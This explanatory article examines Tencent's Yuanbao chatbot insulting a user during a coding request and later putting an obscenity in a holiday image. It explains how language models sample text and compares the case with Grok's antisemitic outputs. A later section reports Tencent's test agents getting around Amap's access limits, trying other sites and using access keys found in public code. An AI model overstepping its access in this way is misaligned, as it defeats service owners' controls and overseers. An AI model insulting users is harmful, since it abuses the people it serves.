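# Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot and its insults to a user asking for code changes, January 2026

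## What is Yuanbao, and how does it produce a reply?

Yuanbao is a chatbot from Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat and games such as *Honour of Kings*. People use it like ChatGPT, to look things up, draft text and write code. Its name is the Chinese word for a boat-shaped gold or silver ingot once used as money. In early January 2026, Yuanbao answered a user's request for code changes with insults. Tencent apologised and attributed the replies to a rare anomaly in the model's output.

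### Tencent's assistant

Yuanbao owes much of its reach to WeChat, a messaging app that now also offers payments, shops, news accounts and short videos. WeChat and Weixin, its version for mainland China, together had 1.418 billion monthly users at the end of 2025, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). WeChat users can open Yuanbao inside the app, and Tencent also offers it as a separate app.

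Tencent launched Yuanbao, a chatbot built on its own Hunyuan family of language models, in May 2024. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting one piece of text after another. In *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, 司 (2024) of Tencent's research institute puts Hunyuan's size at about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Hunyuan has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network process any given piece of text.

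Early in 2025 Tencent began offering Yuanbao users R1 as an alternative to Hunyuan. R1 is a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek that writes out its working before it answers. Yuanbao briefly topped the free-app chart in Apple's Chinese App Store that March, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article. Tencent was also advertising heavily, and KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* cites an estimate that Yuanbao's ad spending had climbed to nearly 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) by July.

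In January 2025 Tencent moved the Yuanbao team from the Technology and Engineering Group, where the chatbot had been something of a technical testbed, to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, according to 吴's Securities Times report *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻* (2026). At first the team released a new version almost every day. By January 2026 Yuanbao's features had spread to dozens of Tencent products, including QQ Music, Tencent Meeting and the comment sections under WeChat's public accounts and videos.

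In December 2025, the month before the insults, some readers found Yuanbao's replies on social platforms so personable that they suspected a Tencent employee was typing them. Tencent answered that the model alone writes every reply labeled "AI-generated", Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported.

By then Yuanbao was third among China's AI apps. QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, counted 20.84 million weekly users for it in December 2025, compared with 155 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 81.56 million for DeepSeek's own app (GMT8 Press, *In the domestic market, AI large models "dig powder"*, 2025). The Star reported that tens of millions of people used Yuanbao every day, which is hard to reconcile with 20.84 million a week. The most likely reason for the difference is that QuestMobile's ranking covers only standalone apps, so it leaves out people who use Yuanbao inside WeChat.

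Tencent promoted Yuanbao again at the Lunar New Year with a 1 billion yuan giveaway. Daily users rose from 20 million in early February 2026 to 50 million on 16 February, according to survey data in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*, and then fell more sharply than those of Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen. These counts are rough. In the same survey, Qwen peaked at 30 million daily users, but QuestMobile counted more than 73.5 million Qwen users on 7 February, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026).

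Even after these gains, Yuanbao trailed its rivals. TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reported that QuestMobile's top tier in May 2026 consisted of Doubao, with 382 million monthly users, Qwen, with 167 million, and DeepSeek, with 130 million. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Yuanbao had fallen short of the company's early hopes. He said Tencent had cut spending on it substantially and had shifted its aim from gaining users to improving what Yuanbao can do. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour: Yuanbao for consumers who want information and advice, WorkBuddy for office tasks, and a newer assistant, Xiaowei, within WeChat.

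Yuanbao's monthly users were still growing in the third quarter of 2026, however, according to 钛媒体's *元宝退？WorkBuddy进*, a commentary published two days after Lau's remarks. Xiaowei had already passed 30 million daily users by then. Lau expected opening Xiaowei to everyone on WeChat to still cost less per quarter than Tencent was spending on Yuanbao at the start of the year.

### From message to reply

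In the January episode, the user asked Yuanbao to fix a bug that stopped an emoji or sticker feature from responding to double-clicks, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Yuanbao's software may differ in its details, but chatbots that run on language models all handle such a message in roughly the same way.

The app sends the message to a server, where a program assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context usually starts with hidden instructions from the company, such as the assistant's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The earlier messages from both the user and the chatbot follow, including any code the user pasted in, and the new request goes at the end. Special markers between the pieces show who wrote each one. If the user has attached a file or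 switched on web search, the program adds that text too.

The program has to do this for every message because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. If the user writes a fifth time because the stickers still ignore double-clicks, the model receives the first four requests and its replies to them again, along with the new message. An exchange in which each reply depends on the messages before it is called a multi-turn conversation, and its context grows quickly when the subject is code. Every model has a maximum context length. Once a conversation exceeds it, the program must drop or shorten something, usually the oldest messages.

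Next, software splits the context into tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts one at a time. A token is often a word or part of one. In program code, a common term such as "function" is usually a single token, while an unusual variable name is split into several. In Chinese, a token often covers one or two characters. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that in recent models often has more than a hundred thousand entries.

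The model turns each token in the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a step called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens. This can link a complaint at the end of the context ("it still doesn't work") to the few lines of code that handle double-clicks, perhaps hundreds of lines earlier. The last layer estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After a request for a bug fix, most of the probability would normally go to tokens that begin a short acknowledgement, an explanation or a block of code.

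In a separate step called sampling, the software chooses the next token at random according to the probabilities the model gives. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the context, and the model calculates a new set of probabilities for the token after it. Writing forty lines of code takes several hundred repetitions of these steps.

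No finished draft of the reply exists before the first token appears. The software normally does not change a token after choosing it, so the early part of a reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. The process stops when the software samples a special token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit. A model such as R1 generates text in the same way, but it first writes out its working, which is often longer than the answer and which an app can hide or display separately. The working stays in the context while the model writes the answer.

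Text usually has to pass an output filter, separate software that can block a reply, before it reaches the user. The filter can be a simple list of banned words or a second, smaller model that only classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable. If a reply fails the check, the user sees a stock message instead. Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still producing it, so the filter has to check the text piece by piece, and some apps also withdraw replies already on the screen. Filtering does not change the probabilities inside the model. Tencent did not describe Yuanbao's filter in its January apology.

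If the reply passes, the user reads it and tries the code. If the user writes back, the program assembles a new context that includes Yuanbao's reply.

### Where the probabilities come from

A new model starts with random parameters and predicts nothing useful. In pre-training, the first and by far the larger stage of training, it learns to predict text written mostly by people, including web pages, books, forum threads and computer code with programmers' comments. The training software gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model calculates probabilities for the next token. The software compares these with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is close to zero when the probability is near one and large when the probability is near zero. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the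 direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and how people talk to one another, because all of these help it predict the next token. The resulting model continues text. Given a message about a broken sticker feature, it might write a fix, or it might write a post from a second forum user reporting the same bug.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a helpful and polite assistant. Developers commonly begin by writing or collecting example conversations with the kind of replies they want. They train the model to predict those replies token by token, as in pre-training but on far less text. The model then writes several replies to the same request, and each gets a score. The scores may come from people, from another model trained to imitate people's ratings, or, for code, from a test of whether the program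 runs. The training software adjusts the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. This process produces the assistant's persona, the consistent character and tone it adopts in a conversation. Post-training adjusts the same parameters that hold the grammar and programming knowledge, rather than a separate set for the persona. The assistant is polite because those parameters give polite words high probabilities.

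### Which model wrote the January replies?

None of the January reports identifies the model that produced the insulting replies. Tencent's apology referred only to "the model", and no name appears in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026), *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (TechNode, 2026), or the Business Insider and Zhitongcaijing reports. The Star mentions both Hunyuan and R1, but only in its short history of the app. Users could choose between the two model families, so knowing that the replies came from Yuanbao doesn't show which model produced them.

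The name of the model family alone would not settle the question either, because Hunyuan changed a great deal around this time. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff in late January 2026 that the company had rebuilt the research team over the past year and tied the development of Hunyuan and Yuanbao more closely together, according to 吴. The annual results already refer to a version 3.0, and *腾讯为何致歉？* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent released the next generation, Hy4, in November. DeepSeek publishes R1's parameters for anyone to download. A company that runs R1 on its own servers can write its own hidden instructions for it and train it further, so an insult from "DeepSeek" inside Yuanbao could still result partly from Tencent's work.

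Without the model's name and version, nobody outside Tencent can look up how its developers trained it, check whether other users of the same model got similar replies, or run the request on it again. A test on Yuanbao today would probably reach a newer model. Outsiders can use what language models have in common to work out which causes of the insults are plausible, but not which one produced them in January.

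## What did Yuanbao say to the user, and how good is the evidence?

A user with the handle Jianghan made the replies public on 2 January 2026 in a post on RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media app. Jianghan wrote that Yuanbao had answered ordinary coding requests with insults, and shared screenshots and a screen recording.

Tencent apologised in the comments under the post on Saturday and attributed the insults to a rare model error, according to The Star. Other outlets picked up the story over the weekend. The post was gone by Monday morning, and none of the reports explains who removed it or why. Business Insider still found copies of the screenshots on RedNote on Tuesday, 6 January.

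Some sources give different dates. Gizchina's *China Mobile Pulse* (2026) dates both the screenshots and Tencent's reply to Sunday, 4 January. *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the same date. The Star reports that Tencent replied the day before, so Sunday is probably when news coverage spread. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 2 January in *インシデント 1382* (2026), but that is the date of the post. No report dates the conversation itself, which could have taken place earlier.

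### The request and the replies

Jianghan asked for working code to fix the double-click bug, which is a routine job. A program runs a piece of code when it detects two quick clicks, so the repair is mostly a matter of finding out why that code no longer runs. The phrase "emoji or sticker" in the English reports probably translates a single Chinese word, *biǎoqíng* (表情), which covers both the small standard symbols and the larger pictures that people send in chats.

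Business Insider reported that in one exchange Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and added, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." A plugin is a ready-made add-on, so the reply included a usable suggestion, to install an existing sticker feature instead of writing one. The mention of emoji also ties the insult to Jianghan's task, because a reply from another user's conversation would be unlikely to mention them.

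Li translated a longer outburst, which attacks the user more than the request. It opens with "Why are you so annoying?", compares the user to "a pain in the ass", says the user wastes other people's time every day, and ends with "Get lost now!" The Star quotes another line, "Can't you debug it yourself?" The complaint about other people's time sounds more like a tired colleague than a chatbot, and some people on Chinese social media suspected that a person had typed the replies.

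Jianghan counted two insulting replies within two hours, which matters for any claim about how rare the fault was. No report gives both replies in order, so the passages in Business Insider and Li may be those two replies or parts of the same one.

Jianghan also denied provoking the insults. According to the post, the prompts contained no banned or sensitive words, meaning the kind of political, sexual or abusive language that Chinese platforms block. Zhitongcaijing added that Jianghan had used no special characters, which is presumably relevant because odd strings of symbols can sometimes make a language model produce abnormal output.

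### The Chinese behind the translations

Yuanbao wrote in Chinese. Different English reports use "stupid", "dumb" and "jerk", which may all be translations of the same few words. None of these reports prints the Chinese text. The best guide to it is a clumsy machine translation of Zhitongcaijing's story, which turns Yuanbao's name into "ingots" but is literal enough elsewhere to show the original wording. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), published seven weeks after the January replies, gives another set of translations.

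| Likely Chinese | Meaning | Published translations |
|---|---|---|
| SB需求 (*SB xūqiú*) | idiotic request, or idiot's request | "demand from SB" (Zhitongcaijing), "stupid" (Business Insider), "dumb" (The Star) |
| 事逼 (*shìbī*) | fussy, tiresome person | "force something" (Zhitongcaijing), "a pain in the ass" (Li) |
| 自己改 (*zìjǐ gǎi*) | change it yourself | "change yourself" (Zhitongcaijing) |
| 自己不会调吗 (*zìjǐ bú huì tiáo ma*) | can't you adjust it yourself? | "debug" (The Star), "fix" (TechNode), "adjust" (Wallstreetcn) |
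| 滚 (*gǔn*) | get lost | "go away" (Zhitongcaijing), "get lost" (the other five) |

The first column is a reconstruction, and some parts are more certain than others. There is little doubt about "SB" because the software left it unchanged. The letters stand for *shǎbī* (傻逼), a vulgar word for an idiot. Its second syllable is also a coarse term for the female genitals, so "stupid" and "dumb" are much milder than the original. Chinese internet users often type the initials instead, partly to get past word filters. *Xūqiú* is the usual term in Chinese software work for a requirement, something a client or manager wants a program to do.

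"SB需求" can mean that the request is idiotic or that an idiot made it, because Chinese can place one noun directly before another without marking how they relate. Business Insider and The Star used the first meaning, and the translation software used the second.

The Chinese original of "Force something" is more of a guess. The phrase makes no sense as English, but software could have produced it from *shìbī*, vulgar slang for someone who makes a fuss over small things, because the two characters can separately mean "matter" and "to force". *Shìbī* would also fit the tone of Li's version. TechNode's "jerk" could come from either *shìbī* or SB.

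The three English verbs in the question about doing it yourself probably all translate *tiáo* (调), which means "adjust" and is also the first half of the Chinese word for debugging. *Gǔn* literally means "roll" and is a blunt way of telling someone to go away, so "get lost" is a fair translation.

Two of these expressions would be hard to filter from a chatbot's output with a list of banned words. A list that contained *shǎbī* would miss the initials unless it included them too. *Gǔn* is also the first character of *gǔndòng* (滚动), "to scroll", so blocking every use of it would block a lot of ordinary help with web pages.

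### Where the reports disagree

TechNode, crediting the Chinese technology site IThome, wrote that "multiple users" had shared screenshots and recordings. The Star, Business Insider, Li and Zhitongcaijing all describe one person. Some of the difference could come from translation, because Chinese nouns usually have no plural form. *Yònghù* (用户) can mean "a user" or "users", so the plurals in Gizchina and Wallstreetcn may be a translator's choice. Translation doesn't explain "multiple" as easily, because a Chinese writer would normally have to state it explicitly. Perhaps several accounts reposted the same images. TechNode gives no details of a second user or conversation, and Jianghan's is the only January complaint that any of the reports describes.

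The AI Incident Database lists WeChat users and RedNote users, as well as Jianghan, among those allegedly harmed, but its only source is Business Insider's article, which describes one person's conversation. No report specifies whether Jianghan used Yuanbao inside WeChat or in the separate app.

The accounts of the task are easier to reconcile. Li says the user was refining code for a website, Zhitongcaijing says the user was modifying and "beautifying" code, and Business Insider describes the bug with double-clicks. These could all describe one job, such as restyling and repairing a web page with a sticker feature. "Beautify" could also mean tidying the layout of the code itself. Business Insider's version is the most specific, and the plugin remark supports it. Only Li mentions a website.

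Li and Zhitongcaijing both call the user "he", but neither gives other evidence that Jianghan is a man. The pronoun is especially weak evidence in a machine translation, because Chinese sentences often omit the subject and the software has to supply one. Chinese writers also use the character for "he" when they don't know a person's sex. Business Insider used "them". The user's occupation is just as uncertain, since someone who asks a chatbot for code changes could be a professional programmer saving time or a person who can't program at all.

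In its apology, as reported by Zhitongcaijing and Business Insider, Tencent said the replies had nothing to do with the user's actions. Gizchina instead attributes the insults to the user's repeated changes of requirements, and presents this as part of Tencent's explanation without quoting Tencent. It also presents the "AI-generated" label on replies as new, although Tencent had already mentioned that label in December. Jianghan may well have asked for several changes, but Gizchina is poor evidence that they set off the insults.

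Zhitongcaijing attributes the apology to Yuanbao's official account, which makes it a company statement. Business Insider attributes it to "the chatbot", which wrongly suggests that the model examined its own logs and diagnosed itself.

### How strong is the evidence?

Yuanbao almost certainly produced the insulting replies. Tencent could compare the post with its own records and had every reason to expose a fake, but it apologised and treated the replies as real output from its model. The images alone would not be enough evidence. Anyone can change the text on a web page with ordinary browser tools and then screenshot or record it, and a user could also tell a chatbot to play a rude character and crop out the instruction.

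The evidence for the exact words is weaker. Tencent confirmed that something abusive appeared, but the published versions of its apology don't repeat the insults, so it didn't confirm each phrase. The six newsrooms' translations broadly agree, but they aren't independent evidence, because everything they quote seems to come from one set of images. Business Insider saw copies of the images on RedNote, while TechNode relied on another outlet's report.

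Jianghan said they did nothing to provoke the replies, and Tencent said its logs supported this. The claim is credible because Tencent would have benefited from blaming the user, though the company did not publish the logs. The OECD entry states as fact that there was "no provocation", in a summary labelled "AI generated". The evidence for two insults in two hours is weaker. That count comes from Jianghan, who offered the recording as proof, and Tencent's reported statement neither confirms nor disputes it.

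None of the reports prints a full transcript, which would settle much of this. Li wrote that the post included a screenshot of the whole conversation, but The Star and Zhitongcaijing mention no complete record, and two hours of work on code would normally fill many screens. A transcript would show how often Jianghan asked for changes and in what tone, whether the pasted code contained anything rude, such as an earlier programmer's irritable comment, and whether both insults came in the same conversation.

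## What did Tencent find, and did the insults stop?

In January, Tencent's official Yuanbao account apologised for the bad experience in a comment of a few sentences under Jianghan's post. According to Zhitongcaijing, which has the fullest version, the account said staff had checked the logs and confirmed that the insults were "unrelated to user operation" and that no person had written the reply. It called the replies a low-probability abnormal output and said the model may occasionally make unexpected mistakes. It also announced an internal investigation and "optimizations" to try to prevent a repeat.

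Tencent had completed only the log check at that point. It answered the day after Jianghan's post, so the check took about a day at most, over China's New Year holiday. A day is enough to look up one user's conversation, but probably not to work out why a model wrote what it did.

By calling the insults an abnormal output, Tencent said only that the model had departed from its normal behaviour. The screenshots already showed this, so it was not a result of the check. Tencent also called such outputs "low-probability", meaning that they are rare, but gave no figure.

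English reports differ on how much Tencent promised. TechNode reported that the company pledged to prevent similar incidents through technical upgrades. Zhitongcaijing reported only that Tencent would "try to" do so, which is probably closer to what Tencent wrote because it is a direct translation of the comment.

### What server logs can show

Logs are records that software writes automatically as it runs. Tencent has not described Yuanbao's logs, but a chatbot's log typically includes the time of each reply, the account, the model version and settings such as temperature. Many companies also keep the reply's text and its full context, including hidden instructions.

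With records like these, Tencent's staff could check whether Jianghan had cropped out an instruction to be rude, and which model produced the reply. They could also check what the same server sent other users in the same few minutes. If several of those users also received strange replies, the likely cause would be a serving fault, an error in the software or hardware that runs the model.

Logs are much less useful for explaining why the model made "get lost" likely enough to appear. That depends on how billions of parameters processed the particular context, and a log records only the input and output. Most systems don't save the probabilities either, because they would take up an enormous amount of space.

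Engineers would need to run an experiment to learn more. They could feed the same context to the same version of the model a few thousand times and count the insults. If insults kept appearing, they could remove parts of the context, such as a hidden instruction or an early message, until the insults stopped. Tencent could easily afford this, and it may be what the company meant by an internal investigation.

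Tencent's phrase "unrelated to user operation" presumably means that Jianghan did not ask for the insults, provoke them or tamper with the app, and logs can support that. The phrase would be false if it meant that nothing Jianghan wrote influenced the reply, because the user's messages are part of the context. "Operation" is probably a translation of *cāozuò* (操作), an ordinary word for what a person does in an app.

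### Did a person write the replies?

Tencent had a strong reason to deny that an employee wrote the insults, because a staff member reading a private conversation and swearing at the user would be a worse scandal than a faulty model. Its denial therefore needs other evidence to support it.

The suspicion went back to Yuanbao's public comments of December 2025. Zhitongcaijing reported that readers liked their "emotional value", a fashionable Chinese phrase for the ability to make someone feel better. Some thought an "editor shift" wrote the comments. "Editor" here is probably a translation of *xiǎobiān* (小编), "little editor", the usual name for the employee who runs a company's social media account. The guess was reasonable, because Chinese readers are used to such employees joking with customers under a brand's name.

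Tencent said that the model alone writes comments labelled as AI-generated, but its answer did not cover unlabelled comments. Staff may write those, and they presumably write some of what appears under Yuanbao's name, including the January apology. No report specifies whether Jianghan's screenshots showed the label.

When people again suspected in January that a person was writing Yuanbao's replies, The Star reported that Tencent had checked its logs and found no evidence of this. That is slightly weaker than Zhitongcaijing's translation, in which Tencent confirmed that no person wrote them. Nobody outside the company has examined the logs.

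Still, a human is very unlikely to have written the insults. Tencent had no obvious reason to put an employee into one routine coding conversation among millions. The employee would have had to follow the code, interrupt the model and type a reply quickly enough for the user not to notice a delay, then do it again within two hours. None of the reports on the screen recording mentions an unusual pause. The human tone is weak evidence, because models are commonly trained on programming forums, which contain plenty of bad-tempered replies to beginners.

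People can also affect a reply without typing it, such as by writing the chatbot's hidden instructions or choosing examples for its post-training. In TechNode's summary, Tencent ruled out "human intervention", which could include these indirect influences. In Zhitongcaijing's translation, Tencent ruled out only a "manual response".

Tencent kept making Yuanbao more humanlike after the incident. In March 2026 it added eyes to the chatbot's logo, according to the technology site DoNews.

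### The New Year's Eve greeting

In the second case, on 16 February 2026, Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao to make a greeting image, the kind people send to relatives and colleagues over the holiday. Wallstreetcn reported that he gave about five instructions, changing the request each time because he didn't like the result. He said he had used no banned words or suggestive expressions.

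The early images were disappointing, but their content was normal. One carried the blessing "Happy New Year, may your career be smooth". After his last change, Yuanbao replaced the blessing with an obscenity about his mother. Wallstreetcn prints it as "Your mother is a X" and TechNode as "Your mom [expletive]", so a newsroom presumably substituted the X for a coarse word.

The picture may have included the man himself. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) lists "portrait rights" among the interests at stake, which would make most sense if he had uploaded a photograph. But the entry's text is AI-generated, and neither news report mentions a photograph.

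Tencent has not explained how Yuanbao makes images. In many chatbots, a language model reads the conversation and writes a description of the picture, including any words that should appear in it, and a separate image model then draws it. If Yuanbao worked this way, the obscenity probably came from the language model. When image models get Chinese characters wrong, they usually leave out strokes or draw characters that don't exist. This insult was legible and appeared exactly where the blessing had been, which suggests that the words changed before the image was drawn.

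An insult inside a picture is also harder to block, because a filter that checks only the text of a reply would miss it. The filter would have to recognise the characters in the finished picture or check the description before the image model received it.

Yuanbao's official account replied under the post, and Chinese media covered the case on 25 February, nine days after Lunar New Year's Eve. This time Tencent attributed the insult to abnormal output while the model was processing a multi-turn conversation. It said it had urgently corrected the problem and improved the user experience.

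The new wording is more specific than the January statement, but it still describes when the fault occurred rather than what caused it. Most people who ask a chatbot to revise a picture do so over several turns, and very few receive an obscenity. The new wording does make the user's messages part of the explanation, because they are among the turns the model was processing. Tencent did not blame the man, and asking for a different picture five times is ordinary use.

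Tencent also did not explain the urgent correction. Retraining and testing a large model usually takes weeks or more. A company in a hurry is more likely to add words to a filter, edit the model's hidden instructions, limit how much of the earlier conversation the model reads, or return to a previous version. Some of these measures could stop insults from reaching users even if no one knew why the model produced them.

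Lunar New Year's Eve came about six weeks after Tencent announced its January investigation. The resulting changes may not have been ready, or they may have covered written replies but not images. The two cases may also have had different causes. Tencent's February comment, as reported by Wallstreetcn and TechNode, did not mention the January case. According to the OECD entry, the company acknowledged "similar past issues", but in the news reports the journalists, rather than Tencent, connect the two cases.

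### Has Tencent published what it found?

As of early December 2026, Tencent does not appear to have published findings from its January investigation or explained what it corrected in February. It has not said how many users were affected or which model was involved in either case.

Companies rarely publish a full investigation of one rude reply, so the lack of a report is not strange. But companies can give more detail. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, did so in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, wrote antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

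xAI traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and it ran for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

xAI then looked for the specific sentences responsible. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company described running "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes, much like removing parts of a context to find out what triggers an insult. xAI identified three passages in the instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.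 Together, xAI concluded, these had led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to copy hateful language from earlier posts in a thread.

xAI deleted the old code and published Grok's new instructions, which gave outsiders something to check, but the company's account was not necessarily complete. Two days before Willison's post, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) had pointed to a different change, a public instruction xAI added over the 4 July weekend that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That instruction is not among the three passages the company later blamed.

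Yuanbao's hidden instructions would be worth seeing for the same reason. An instruction to sound like a person might help explain the charming comments in December, and a badly written one could have had other effects in a long conversation about code. There is no evidence that this happened, but Tencent could test it the way xAI did.

xAI faced more pressure than Tencent. Grok's posts praising Hitler were public and numerous, so a short apology would not have satisfied many people. Yuanbao insulted one person in a private conversation, then another person six weeks later.

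Tencent gave a somewhat fuller account of a different case in October 2026. It involved AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The research group Swarmchasers had reported that agents on servers it linked to Tencent Cloud were trying to get around access limits on Amap, Alibaba's map service. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) describes 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, most of which failed. The agents were looking for information such as which entrances people commonly use at parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked them, some tried other websites or used access keys they had found in publicly available code.

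Two days after the report, Tencent's Hunyuan unit confirmed that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. It said the activity did not come from Hunyuan models and that its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It was tightening network access and monitoring the agents more closely.

These are specific measures, unlike "optimisation". Tencent still didn't name the models or explain why the agents behaved as they did. It was also harder for Tencent to be vague this time, because Swarmchasers had already published dates and a count, whereas Jianghan had only screenshots and a recording. Beijing News's *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* (2026) reported that the researchers had also hidden text in web pages to attract the agents and start conversations with them.

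| Case | Explanation | Method of checking | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Rare abnormal output | Server logs | "Optimisation", no details |
| Yuanbao, February 2026 | Abnormal output in a multi-turn conversation | Not described | An urgent correction, no details |
| Grok, July 2025 | An update restored old instructions | Experiments on the instructions | Deleted the old code, published new instructions |
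| Tencent's test agents, October 2026 | Unintended browsing during tests of outside models | A review, no method given | Tighter network access, closer monitoring |

### Did the insults stop?

Yuanbao is known to have insulted two users, one in January and one in February. The Star found no reports of it insulting users in conversation before the January case, and no report of a third case seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

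DoNews's running list of Yuanbao stories contains both insult cases and no later ones. It is a useful check because it includes fairly small complaints, such as a March 2025 dispute over the app's terms of service. But the list comes from a single outlet and has no entries between early June and October 2026, so it provides little evidence about those months.

Journalists would miss many insults anyway. They would notice one only if a user took a screenshot, posted it and attracted enough attention. A third rude reply would be less novel than the first, and many users would probably close the app or ask again. Yuanbao's audience also shrank after the holiday, so there were fewer conversations in which a rare fault could appear.

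Tencent also released a new Hunyuan model, Hy3 Preview, on 23 April. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026) reported that the model has 295 billion parameters and that Yuanbao was to switch to it from DeepSeek as its main model. Global Neighbours' *Tencent Cloud expands AI agent push as Yuanbao races to catch rivals* reported that about 80% of Yuanbao's users later moved to Hy3 Preview. If the insults stopped after April, the new model could be the reason, whether or not the February correction worked.

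Caixin's report also gives a clue about which model insulted Jianghan. If DeepSeek was still Yuanbao's main model in April, it may well have been the main one in January too, so a DeepSeek model is somewhat more likely to have written those replies. But Jianghan could have chosen Hunyuan, and Tencent could have changed the default between January and April. The clue is less useful for the February picture, since an image feature may use different models from those that answer coding questions.

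Tencent could determine whether the insults stopped much better than the press can. It could search Yuanbao's stored replies for the insults in the two known cases and for similar phrases, then compare how often they appeared before and after each correction. It has not published such figures.

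## What does a "low-probability" model output mean?

Tencent called the January insults a low-probability output but gave no figure. A rate of one insult in 10 million replies, for example, would fit that description. Every conversation could carry the same tiny risk, in which case Jianghan was unlucky. The same rate could also result if nearly all conversations were safe but a very few contexts made an insult quite likely. A user who has been insulted once is much more likely to be insulted again in the second case than in the first.

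### How an unlikely token gets chosen

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any number. The sampling software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T)]

Here sᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. Since exp(x) is never zero, every token has some chance of appearing, however badly it fits.

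Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and the model gave them these scores for the start of a reply about broken code:

| Token | Score | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 12 | 94.6% | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Here | 10 | 5.4% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Idiot | 0 | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 684,000 | 1 in 185,000 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 hardly changes how often the reply starts with "Sure", but it makes "Idiot" about 43 times as likely. A small change in settings can therefore make rare outputs much more likely without noticeably affecting ordinary ones.

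Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. For a set of small, downloadable Hunyuan models, Tencent (2025) recommends a temperature of 0.7 and two such cut-offs. Top-k keeps only the 20 most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities reach a total of 80%, then drops the rest. In the example, "Sure" passes 80% by itself, so the software would always choose it and never "Idiot". For a newer model, vLLM's guide *Hy3 preview* lists Tencent's recommended settings as a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 100%, which removes nothing.

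Tencent has not published Yuanbao's sampling settings, which would help explain the January replies. If its cut-offs are like those for the small models, a one-in-a-million token would almost always be excluded, so an insult would have to start with one of the tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities. Bad luck in sampling would then be a poor explanation, and something in the context must have made a hostile reply likely.

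### From one token to a whole insult

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability of a complete reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. Because one rude word can make the next more likely, a long insult can be nearly as likely as a single rude word.

In Li's translation, which this example treats as Yuanbao's original wording, the outburst begins "Why are you so annoying?" The first four words are harmless, since the reply could have gone on to ask why the user was so sure that the double-click code was running. If one reply in 10 starts that way and "annoying" then has a chance of one in a million, the chance of the whole question is one in 10 million. After that, the model is continuing a text in which the assistant has just insulted the user, and such text usually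 gets worse. If the rest stays hostile nine times out of ten, the chance of a hostile reply is 0.9 in 10 million, barely lower than the chance of the opening question alone. If five rude expressions were instead independent one-in-a-million accidents, the chance of all five would be one in 10³⁰, and nobody would ever see such a reply.

Post-training may protect the opening words of a reply more than the rest. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes evidence that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens, which then steer what follows. That work is about refusing malicious requests and may not apply to politeness. A model can also recover from a bad start by apologising in the next sentence, though Yuanbao's model did not, judging by the published translations.

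### How many insults a day?

Tencent does not publish how many replies Yuanbao writes. If it wrote 20 million a day, one for each daily user in early February 2026, and each reply had a one-in-10-million chance of being an insult, it would produce an average of two insults a day, or about 730 a year. About one day in seven would have none.

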